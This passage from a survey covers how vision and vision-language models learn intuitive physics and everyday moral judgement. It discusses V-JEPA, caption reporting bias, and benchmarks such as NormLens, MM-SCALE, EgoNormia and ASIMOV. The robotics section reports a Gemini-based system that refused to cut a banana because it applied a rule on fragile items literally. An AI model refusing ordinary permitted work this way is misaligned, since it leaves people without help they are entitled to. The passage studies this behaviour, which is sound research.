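error = ‖ predictor(encoder(visible parts)) − encoder′(hidden parts) ‖₁

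The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and encoder′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the model predicts these lists rather than pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of ripples on a pond.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this teaches a model everyday physics, using a method borrowed from infant research. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The model was right if the impossible video had the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

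V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a test with simple animated scenes, but only 66% and 62% on two other tests. It did well on whether objects continue to exist when hidden and whether they keep their shape, but no better than untrained networks on whether solid objects can pass through each other or how they collide. Garrido and colleagues point out that the model handled only three or four seconds of video at a time and learned by watching, without acting on anything.

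A version trained on just 128 hours of video scored above 70% on the IntPhys tasks. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence that basic physical knowledge need not be built in. Four months later, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested similar models on more realistic scenes, with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
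|---|---:|---:|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

The models' scores are on the high side because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The models must have scored well on the first test partly because it was simple.

Neither more video nor video closer to what children see made a clear difference to V-JEPA models' scores on IntPhys 2. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50%. The earlier version trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need data about actions,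 since children learn by pushing and dropping things as well as by watching. They did not test this, and their footage is a small fraction of what a child sees.

Models that score low on these tests may still have learned something relevant. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained small networks to judge physical plausibility from the internal states of unmodified video models. On IntPhys 2, the best of these networks ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones in 73.9% of scenes, compared with about one in six for guessing. The network had learned from labelled examples, so the result shows that the video model contains the information, but not that it uses it. Language models show a similar gap between having knowledge and using it.

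Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found such a gap in V-JEPA 2. They hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction for the hidden region with two scenes, one with the ball still there and one without it. In the standard test, one version of the model favoured the ball's presence in 92% of scenes at the start, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The model also lost track of a ball carried inside a closed box, even though its encoder, when given the whole video, still represented the box's contents for more than three seconds.

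This model had scored 84.2% on the original IntPhys. Brief training on artificial scenes with boxes taught it to expect the ball to be there when a box opened, and raised its score to 93.3%. Training on scenes without boxes also raised the score, but didn't teach it to expect the ball. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model remembers hidden objects. A child's closed hand hides a coin just as the box hides the ball, and a system that forgets the coin can't foresee what will happen at the socket.

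### How captions bring the omission back

Video prediction needs no captions, but a system that answers questions about pictures has to connect them with words. Most vision-language models learn that connection from captions, and people who write captions leave out the obvious, as other writers do. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines four kinds of information that captions tend to omit: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after.

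The study searched the training data of three open models, and COCO's captions, for words such as "under", "seven", "not" and "before". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers checked samples of 100 by hand to estimate the share of texts that used such words to describe something visible. The table gives these estimates as percentages.

| Training data | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
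|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by crowdworkers) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The estimates are rough because the word lists were short and the samples small, but the gap is large.

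Captions written by a model don't solve the problem. GPT-4, which generated much of LLaVA's data, was instructed to mention positions and numbers. It did so more often than COCO's crowdworkers, but it made mistakes, such as writing "left of" for objects on the right. A model trained on such captions may learn these errors.

The study then tested whether models had these abilities anyway. Each test asks a model to match a picture with a description:

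- Spatial: is one household object on, under, left of or right of another? (412 items)
- Counting: how many objects are there, from two to ten? (507 items)
- Negation: which of four properties does the object not have? (800 items)
- Temporal: does the picture show the moment before or after an event? (200 items)

The table shows some of the scores as percentages. The study estimates that people would score 100 on every test.

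| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| The same, with translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
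| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". In each item, three of the four captions deny a property that the object has, such as "a car that is not red" beside a picture of a red car. A model that ignores "not" rates those three captions as the best matches, so recognising the properties more accurately lowers its score.

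The researchers tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pairs. Larger models and more data did not improve spatial or temporal scores, and improved negation only slightly, leaving an error rate of about 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Counting was also the ability mentioned most often in LAION's captions.

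Speakers of other languages might have mentioned what English speakers left out, so the study tested a model whose training data also included captions translated into English. This model scored lower than the English-only model on three tests and slightly higher on negation, where it was still worse than guessing. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages omit these things. One model's scores can't support a conclusion that broad, but they do show that adding translations was not enough.

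Some models from 2024 did far better. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all scored above 90% on the spatial test and above 80% on counting and time. Even Qwen2-VL 7B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 98.3% on the spatial test. Negation remained difficult. The developers of these models haven't published full details of their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better captions, scale or other training. The paper appeared in February 2026 but includes no models released after 2024, so its scores don't show what the best models can do now.

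The results are also only indirect evidence about common sense. To see that a mug is under a chair, a model has to read a particular fact from a picture, and it could fail at this even if it has learned where mugs are usually kept. The temporal test comes closest to testing general knowledge, because telling "before" from "after" in a single image requires some idea of how events unfold.

### Asking for what captions omit

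One way round the bias is to model it. The image-labelling system by Misra and colleagues that Rudinger cites does this by separating what is present from what people mention:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

This lets the system learn that a picture contains a bicycle even when its caption doesn't mention one. In COCO, the most under-reported kind of object was mentioned about half as often as it appeared. Separating the two estimates raised the system's average precision at predicting caption words from 34.0 to 36.3 out of 100. The approach can correct for missing labels, but it needs enough captions that do mention bicycles to learn what they look like.

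A more direct remedy is to ask people for the missing information. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* gave crowdworkers the same 100 COCO images with four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets, including PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data. The fourth asked explicitly for all four kinds of language. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Kind of language | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | All four requested |
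|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The images were the same each time, so they can't explain the differences. People could describe what was absent or what would happen next, but they rarely did unless asked. Asking for one kind of information did little to elicit the others. For example, the LLaVA and PixMo instructions asked for positions and numbers, and temporal language stayed at or near zero.

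Asking for longer captions was not enough either. When the researchers required at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, 10 of 50 captions described positions and 25 gave numbers, but none contained negation or temporal language.

To test whether such captions would improve a model, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 50.7%, so the counting examples account for a modest gain of 3.7 percentage points. These examples came from an existing set of counting questions because collecting new captions on a large scale was too expensive. The researchers did not run the equivalent experiment for negation or time, where the new instructions had the largest effect.

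Asking people to write down what a picture implies resembles ATOMIC, which collected people's descriptions of the unstated causes and effects of events. Someone who sees a photograph of a boy throwing a ball and writes that the ball will fall is adding general knowledge that the picture doesn't contain. Both methods have the same weakness, because someone has to notice a gap before they can ask people to fill it.

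### What people choose to film

Photographs have a selection bias of their own, which adds another term to the earlier formula:

frequency in captions ∝ frequency in the world × chance of being photographed × chance of being mentioned

A system that learns from video alone avoids the last term but not the one before it. In the counting experiment, for example, most of the numbers in the captions were "two", partly because few of the images contained more than two of anything.

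Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *Hollywood in Homes*, noticed the problem when they searched YouTube for ordinary activities, such as drinking from a cup or opening a refrigerator. They mostly found entertaining and unusual clips, since few people upload or watch boring ones. So they paid 267 people to film themselves doing chores at home, and collected 9,848 videos. In a pilot, nobody accepted the job until the pay reached three dollars a video.

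These videos show what everyday actions look like, but not how often people do them. Other workers wrote the scripts from randomly chosen lists of objects and actions, so the lists influenced how often each action appeared in the videos.

*From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) describes a gap between the real world and the "world of tagged things". An image search for "bedroom" returns staged rooms with made beds. One collection contained only 59 examples with refrigerators and 22 with microwaves, even though its makers had searched specifically for people using household appliances.

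Fouhey and colleagues looked instead for ordinary actions in videos that people had posted for other reasons. They searched lifestyle vlogs, in which people film their daily routines, and extracted 114,000 clips from about 10,700 uploaders. They found 296 clips of people using a microwave, although they had not searched for microwaves. The routines may be idealised, but they still include ordinary actions such as pouring coffee.

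The clips showed how much training on staged pictures can mislead a model. The researchers used a network trained on 1.8 million photographs of places to identify the rooms in the vlogs. The right answer was among its top five guesses 43% of the time, down from 85% on its original test. It mistook kitchens for laboratories and ice cream parlours, although people readily agreed on what the rooms were. It did worst on close-ups, because its training photographs mostly showed tidy rooms from a distance.

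That network is now old, and developers train current models on far more varied material. But much of it is still pictures that someone thought worth taking and sharing. Cameras worn by children reduce this bias because they record whatever happens while they are on, though someone still decides when to switch them on.

This selection could distort a moral judge's expectations in the same way as reporting bias. A system that learned its expectations from video would see kidnappings too often and ordinary events, such as a toddler getting tired, too rarely, even if it never read a caption.

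### What a camera can't record

Other facts are missing from pictures because they have no particular appearance. A man wheeling a bicycle looks the same whether he owns it, borrowed it or just stole it. A photograph of two people shaking hands doesn't show what they promised, and one of a surgeon operating doesn't show whether the patient consented. Longer footage may help, for instance by showing the owner handing over the bicycle, but the agreement may date from weeks earlier.

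None of the studies above measured how well models learn about ownership, promises or consent from pictures. Some indirect evidence suggests that actions are harder to recognise than objects. In Misra and colleagues' tests on still images, the standard system had an average precision of 41.6 for nouns and 20.7 for verbs. Part of the gap may arise because some verbs are rare or vague. But moral judgement often depends on the intention behind an action, which is harder to see than the action itself. A picture of one person pushing another may show an attack, a game or a rescue from an oncoming car.

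Events that did not happen are even harder to show in an image. A photograph of a cat and a dog shows no parrot, fire or burglar, but nothing in the image marks one absence as more important than another. If a lifeguard sits still while someone drowns, only a viewer who knows what lifeguards are supposed to do can see the failure to act.

Text is often the better source for social facts, because people argue about promises, write down who owns what and complain when someone fails to help. COMET, which learned from text, was much better at guessing people's intentions than at predicting what would happen to them. Video may be most useful for learning about such consequences, at least when they are visible. Electricity is difficult to learn about from either text or video. A live socket and a disconnected one in a museum can look identical on film, and a visitor would learn which was which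 from the label on the wall.

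## Moral judgement when the situation is seen

A picture can supply the fact that determines whether an action is wrong. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, give the example of reading a book, which is fine for two people on a sofa but wrong for someone driving a car. Anyone who knows that drivers have to watch the road can tell from a photograph of the driver that reading is wrong there.

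### Reading at the wheel

Han and colleagues built a test called NormLens from cases like this. People struggled to think of varied examples, so the researchers had ChatGPT invent them:

1. Start with an ordinary scene. ChatGPT receives the description of a photograph, such as two people sitting together on a sofa.
2. Invent a contrast. It proposes an action that is fine in that scene, such as reading a book, and a second setting where the same action would be wrong, such as driving a car.
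3. Remove failures. It discards cases where the action would be impossible or acceptable in the second setting.
4. Find a picture. A program searches 1.4 million image descriptions for the closest match to the second setting and retrieves the photograph.
5. Ask people. Five people see the photograph and the action, choose "wrong", "okay" or "impossible", and explain why. Another worker reviews the explanations, and the researchers drop any judgement whose explanation this worker rejects.

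The remaining judges were unanimous in 934 of about 2,200 cases. They called the action wrong in 187 of these, okay in 350 and impossible in 397, even though ChatGPT had picked every case as an example of wrongdoing. Some of the mismatch may come from the search, which could retrieve a photograph that didn't quite fit the setting.

The table shows the percentage of unanimous verdicts that several systems matched. The last column is the average of the three before it, so guessing would score 33.3. GPT-4 received only text in this test. Its descriptions of the photographs came from BLIP-2, a vision-language model.

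| System | What it received | Wrong | Okay | Impossible | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Action only | 30.5 | 97.4 | 1.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4 | Action and description | 61.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| BLIP-2 | Action and photograph | 18.7 | 99.4 | 1.3 | 39.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Action and photograph | 24.6 | 98.6 | 2.5 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA | Action and photograph | 3.2 | 98.6 | 1.0 | 34.3 |

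When given only the action, GPT-4 labelled almost everything okay. This was a sensible default, since most of the actions are harmless in most places, but the action alone did not show that the person reading was driving. The descriptions supplied enough of the missing facts to raise GPT-4's score by more than 31 points. Most of that gain came from recognising impossible actions, which takes physical common sense more than moral judgement. Its accuracy on wrong actions doubled, but only to 61.5%.

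BLIP-2's problem was instead that its verdicts did not reflect the facts it could describe. Its descriptions of the photographs contained what GPT-4 needed, yet when BLIP-2 judged the photographs itself, it called nearly everything okay.

Part of the difference is that GPT-4 was a much stronger language model. A fairer comparison uses Vicuna-13B, a small language model that is also part of LLaVA and one version of InstructBLIP. Vicuna scored 39.9% from the action alone and 42.1% with a description, while the two vision-language models built on it scored 34.3% and 39.0% with the photograph. The description therefore helped only a little and the photograph did not help at all, which suggests that Vicuna could make little use of the missing facts.

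Better descriptions did not solve the problem either. Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT the photographs' original descriptions instead of BLIP-2's. Its accuracy on wrong actions rose from 71.1% to 80.2%, but it did worse on okay and impossible ones. ChatGPT had proposed these situations as examples of wrongdoing, so clearer descriptions may simply have led it to repeat its earlier judgement.

Some of the weakness was easy to reduce. Training LLaVA on examples written and labelled by ChatGPT raised its score from 34.3% to 49.7%. These results are from 2023, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since.

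### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

A description may leave out something the photograph shows, so NormLens can't fully separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of seeing the situation. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tried to hold the facts constant. They presented each dilemma as text, as an image in the style of a video game with the text printed on it, and as the model's own written account of that image. All six models they tested could read the printed text almost perfectly.

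In one experiment, models chose whether to act in dilemmas where acting meant sacrificing some people to save others, with ratios from one saved for every ten sacrificed to ten saved for every one. When Llama 3.2 90B was given the dilemma as text, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio improved. When it was given the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA 34B rarely acted in the text version and almost always acted in the image version. When given their own descriptions of the image, most models made decisions close to those they made in the text version, so the extra detail in the scene did not cause the difference.

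Yang and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but their results don't show why the models' decisions changed. It is also debatable which decisions were better. Someone can refuse to kill one person to save ten without lacking common sense. Yang and colleagues also count it as a failure that models shown images stopped ranking people by social characteristics, which many would consider an improvement. Still, a model that would use the numbers in a text conversation should also use them when it has read them from a picture. Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent than the 8B version, so larger models may have less of this problem.

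*ABHBench* (2026), published in November, found large shifts in some stronger models too. It compares a written dilemma, whether to sacrifice an android in exchange for information, with the same choice in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine of twelve models decided differently in the two versions, by a lenient statistical standard (p < 0.1). GPT-4.1 mini always sacrificed the android in the written version and never did so in the game. To separate the effect of the pictures from the game's other differences, the researchers added dialogue and then images to the written version. Images made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 much less willing to sacrifice the android, but had no consistent effect on several smaller models. These results don't show whether images improve the models' verdicts, since a change can be reasonable if the picture reveals something relevant, such as fear on a face.

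### Judging several actions against one picture

To find out whether a model uses a picture well, researchers need to know when people think the picture matters. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, collected this for 8,444 images, each paired with several written actions, 21,977 in total. They took everyday situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, dropped those that could not be drawn, and had two image generators illustrate the rest. Three people rated each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) and reported whether the text, the image or both had decided their rating. The majority answer was the image for 10,309 actions, both for 7,641 and the text for 4,027.

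One image shows a visibly overheated person in a public place in daylight, with a concerned older adult nearby. Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky in writing, but raters who saw this scene considered it neutral and said that both the text and the image had influenced their judgement. Pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle is wrong whatever the picture shows, and raters said they had judged this from the text alone.

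The main test uses pairs of actions that share an image and whose average ratings differ by at least one point. A model rates both actions, and is right if it gives the higher rating to the one people preferred. Ties earn half a point:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 53% and 62% across three styles of prompt, where guessing would score 50%. Park and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing each rater with the other two, which gave a score of 71.8%. When they removed the actions that raters disagreed about most, the human score rose to 79.9% and the models' scores rose to between 58% and 66%, so human disagreement does not explain the gap.

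Despite these mistakes, every model scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on NDCG, a common measure of ranking quality. But the ratings from GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini were off by about 1.4 to 1.6 points on average. A system that answered "4" every time would be off by only about 0.9, judging by the spread of ratings in the whole collection.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Claude's score fell from 58.3% to 53.1%, partly because it used fewer of the five ratings and so produced more ties.

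The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. Raters saw an image and judged its actions one after another, so they could adjust each rating in light of the others. The models judged each action in a separate request. They might do better if they could compare the two actions directly, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

### Do the stated reasons depend on the picture?

A model can reach the right verdict without using the image, or describe the image at length and then ignore it. Park and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to assess, from each explanation the models gave, whether the verdict would plausibly change without the image. An explanation that only mentioned the image did not count as relying on it.

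They then checked whether the ratings behaved as the reasons implied. If the reasons rested on the image, they replaced it with a plain grey patch and asked the model again. If the reasons rested on the text, they replaced the action with a generic placeholder. They recorded how often the rating moved:

shift rate = share of cases where |rating before − rating after| ≥ 1

The first column of figures below shows how often the model's reasons did not depend on the image, for actions where people had relied on it, alone or with the text. The other two columns give the shift rates. All figures are percentages.

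| Model | Reasons did not depend on the image | Rating moved without the image | Rating moved without the action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.0 | 43.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.4 | 32.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.4 | 31.1 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 34.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0 | 42.7 | 61.3 |

Even when a model's reasons seemed to depend on the image, removing the image left its rating unchanged more than half the time. Claude almost never based its reasons on visual details that weren't in the image, but it also used the image least. In the reading example, such a model might describe the steering wheel correctly and still approve of reading the book.

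Removing the action has a larger effect because it leaves the model with nothing specific to judge. A grey patch is also an unusual input, which could itself affect the model. The test therefore measures how sensitive the ratings are to each source, but doesn't show how the model reached them.

The figures for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. In a separate comparison on 500 actions, Claude gave reasons that didn't depend on the image 55% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision 77%, almost the reverse of the figures in the table. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge, agreeing with human reviewers on 71.5% of a sample of 200 explanations. But most of the disagreements were about whether the image mattered alone or together with the text, a distinction that doesn't affect the table's first column.

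The human raters' labels are open to a similar doubt, because they record what the raters believed had influenced them. Park and colleagues compared the new ratings with the original text-only judgements in the Norm Bank and found that the two differed about as often when raters credited the text as when they credited the image. If the raters' reports were accurate, one would expect more differences when they credited the image. The check is rough because the original judgements came from other people using another scale, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the labels as the truth.

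The three proprietary models have wide margins of error. GPT-5.2's basic ordering score of 55.7%, for example, has a 95% interval from 49.3% to 61.7%, which includes chance. The results can't show which of these models is best, but all the intervals lie below the human score.

The images are a further limitation, because a generator that works from a sentence draws mainly what the sentence mentions and may leave out the incidental background that a camera records. The researchers repeated part of the evaluation with 1,000 real photographs and found almost no change in NDCG. But NDCG barely distinguishes good models from bad ones, so the models might still order actions better with real photographs.

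All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. *NormViz* (2026) uses pairs of images that annotators from 16 countries checked. One image in each pair follows a cultural norm and the other breaks it, and a model earns full credit only if it classifies both correctly. This guards against giving full credit to a model that recognises the objects in a scene without knowing the custom.

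### Choosing what to do in a video

A robot or an assistant in a pair of smart glasses has to decide what to do as well as judge what others have done. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such decisions with 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the best option is to move to dry ground before helping, to avoid getting stuck too. For each clip, a model chooses the best of five actions and the best of five justifications, and also picks out all the sensible actions.

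Language models wrote the options, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video. Two people then checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The table shows the percentage of questions for which several systems chose both the right action and the right justification. Always choosing the same option would score 25.3%.

| System | Question only | With a written description | With the video |
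|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | – | 53.7 |
| People | – | – | 92.4 |

This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in NormLens. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions, yet its performance improved little with them and a great deal with the video. By 2025, some models could therefore use visual information that their own descriptions did not convey. But o3-mini did about as well with the descriptions as Gemini 1.5 Flash did with the video, so strong reasoning still made up for much of the missing information.

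Rezaei and colleagues also studied the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25% to misperception. The most common error was choosing an action that made little social sense in the situation. Another was identifying the competing norms but giving priority to the wrong one, which made up a larger share of the errors in better-performing models. These figures depend on the reasons the models stated, which may not be what drove their choices.

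The researchers then gave GPT-4o examples to follow. For each new video, a program found the five most similar situations in the collection and added them to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the relevance of the examples rather than from practice with the format. Past verdicts can therefore partly replace general knowledge when a new case resembles an old one. On the 11 questions about videos from a robot's point of view, the score rose from 1 to 5, but the sample is too small to show much.

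The gap between people and models may look larger than it would in daily life. The models received one frame per second and no sound, so they lacked speech and tone of voice. All the annotators came from the United States, although the clips cover several cultures. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Whose action is it?

What someone ought to do often depends on their role. When a swimmer is in trouble, the lifeguard should dive in, while a bystander who can't swim should call for help. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell their own role from other people's.

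One test used 543 EgoNormia questions that involved someone other than the person wearing the camera, and replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose the new option 51.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%. When the new option was an action from an unrelated video, the model chose it only 9.8% of the time, so it was copying what it saw and was not just confused by a new option.

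Jung and colleagues then built 1,000 new questions from 440 ordinary photographs. For each question, the model must imagine standing where the picture was taken and choose what it could do next. In a baseball scene viewed from behind home plate, the right answer is to judge the pitch as the umpire. The wrong options include holding the bat, which the batter is already doing. The researchers chose actions that only one person can perform, so an answer that copies someone in the picture is always wrong.

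GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 66.1%, compared with about 30% for guessing. It was right 94.3% of the time when the correct answer was to watch or wait, but only 50.9% of the time when the correct answer was to act. One person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5%, but one person's score is weak evidence of how well people do in general.

Further training on existing first-person video data lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9% to 18.2%. Jung and colleagues suggest that such videos let a model rely on visible hands and feet to work out who is acting. Training on questions like those in the test raised Qwen3.5's score from 29.0% to 75.2%. The model then copied other people much less often, but it more often chose actions that were impossible from where it was supposed to be standing.

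Few of these questions are moral, and some depend on accepting that the camera belongs to an umpire rather than a photographer. But mistaking someone else's role for one's own could have moral consequences. An electrician may have good reason to put a metal probe into a socket, but a household robot that copied the electrician, or told a watching child to do so, would have misunderstood who was allowed to do it.

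### Robots and physical danger

A robot that misjudges a situation can directly injure someone. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests called ASIMOV. Some of its questions come from US hospital injury reports. Others use photographs of a robot's surroundings, edited by an image generator to add a hazard such as a small child or a chainsaw.

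Many of these instructions, such as "grab the chainsaw and swing it around", are obviously bad even without the picture. The researchers therefore took further photographs whose instructions can't be judged from the text alone. For example, "Place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

In a live demonstration, a system based on Gemini was given a camera view of a table and an instruction to use the tool on the left, a knife, on whatever was on the board. The system approved when a banana was on the board and objected when a hand was. The instruction was the same both times, so the difference in judgement came from the image.

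The system checked instructions against a written list of rules, and on another occasion it refused to cut a banana because one rule protected fragile items. It had seen the banana correctly but applied the rule literally, lacking the common sense to know that people cut bananas to eat them. Rules still helped on average. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time without rules and 94.7% with a short model-generated list.

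Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed this with ASIMOV-2.0, which includes 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified the most likely injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios. They were less accurate at judging how a proposed action would affect the risk; the best score was 74%.

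The models were worse at recognising danger in video than in text. Accuracy fell by 40 points for GPT-5, 27 points for Claude and less for Gemini. The models knew a lot about how people get hurt but often failed to apply it to what they saw. Part of the gap may have other causes, because the videos show different situations from the text and about two-thirds of them contain no realistic injury. Google DeepMind ran the study and generated the videos with Google's own models, which might have favoured Gemini.

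Another 164 questions test whether a model can keep a robot within its limits. A model might be told that the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, or mustn't touch anything plugged in, and then have to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. To follow it, a model has to estimate an object's weight from its appearance or notice a cable, and then connect that fact with the rule.

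Jindal and colleagues reduced rule-breaking by training a robotics model on 200 examples that listed each object in the picture and stated whether it satisfied the rule. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the leading models. With so few examples, it probably learned to check each object before answering rather than learning much about weights or cables.

Newer robotics models have improved further. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's article about an April 2026 model, reports that Google's robotics models beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on tasks modelled on injury reports, by 6% in text and 10% in video. Google DeepMind (2026) released the next version on 30 July, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a human-safety test. Google makes both the models and the ASIMOV tests, so an outside evaluation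 would be stronger evidence that the robots will notice the hand on the board.
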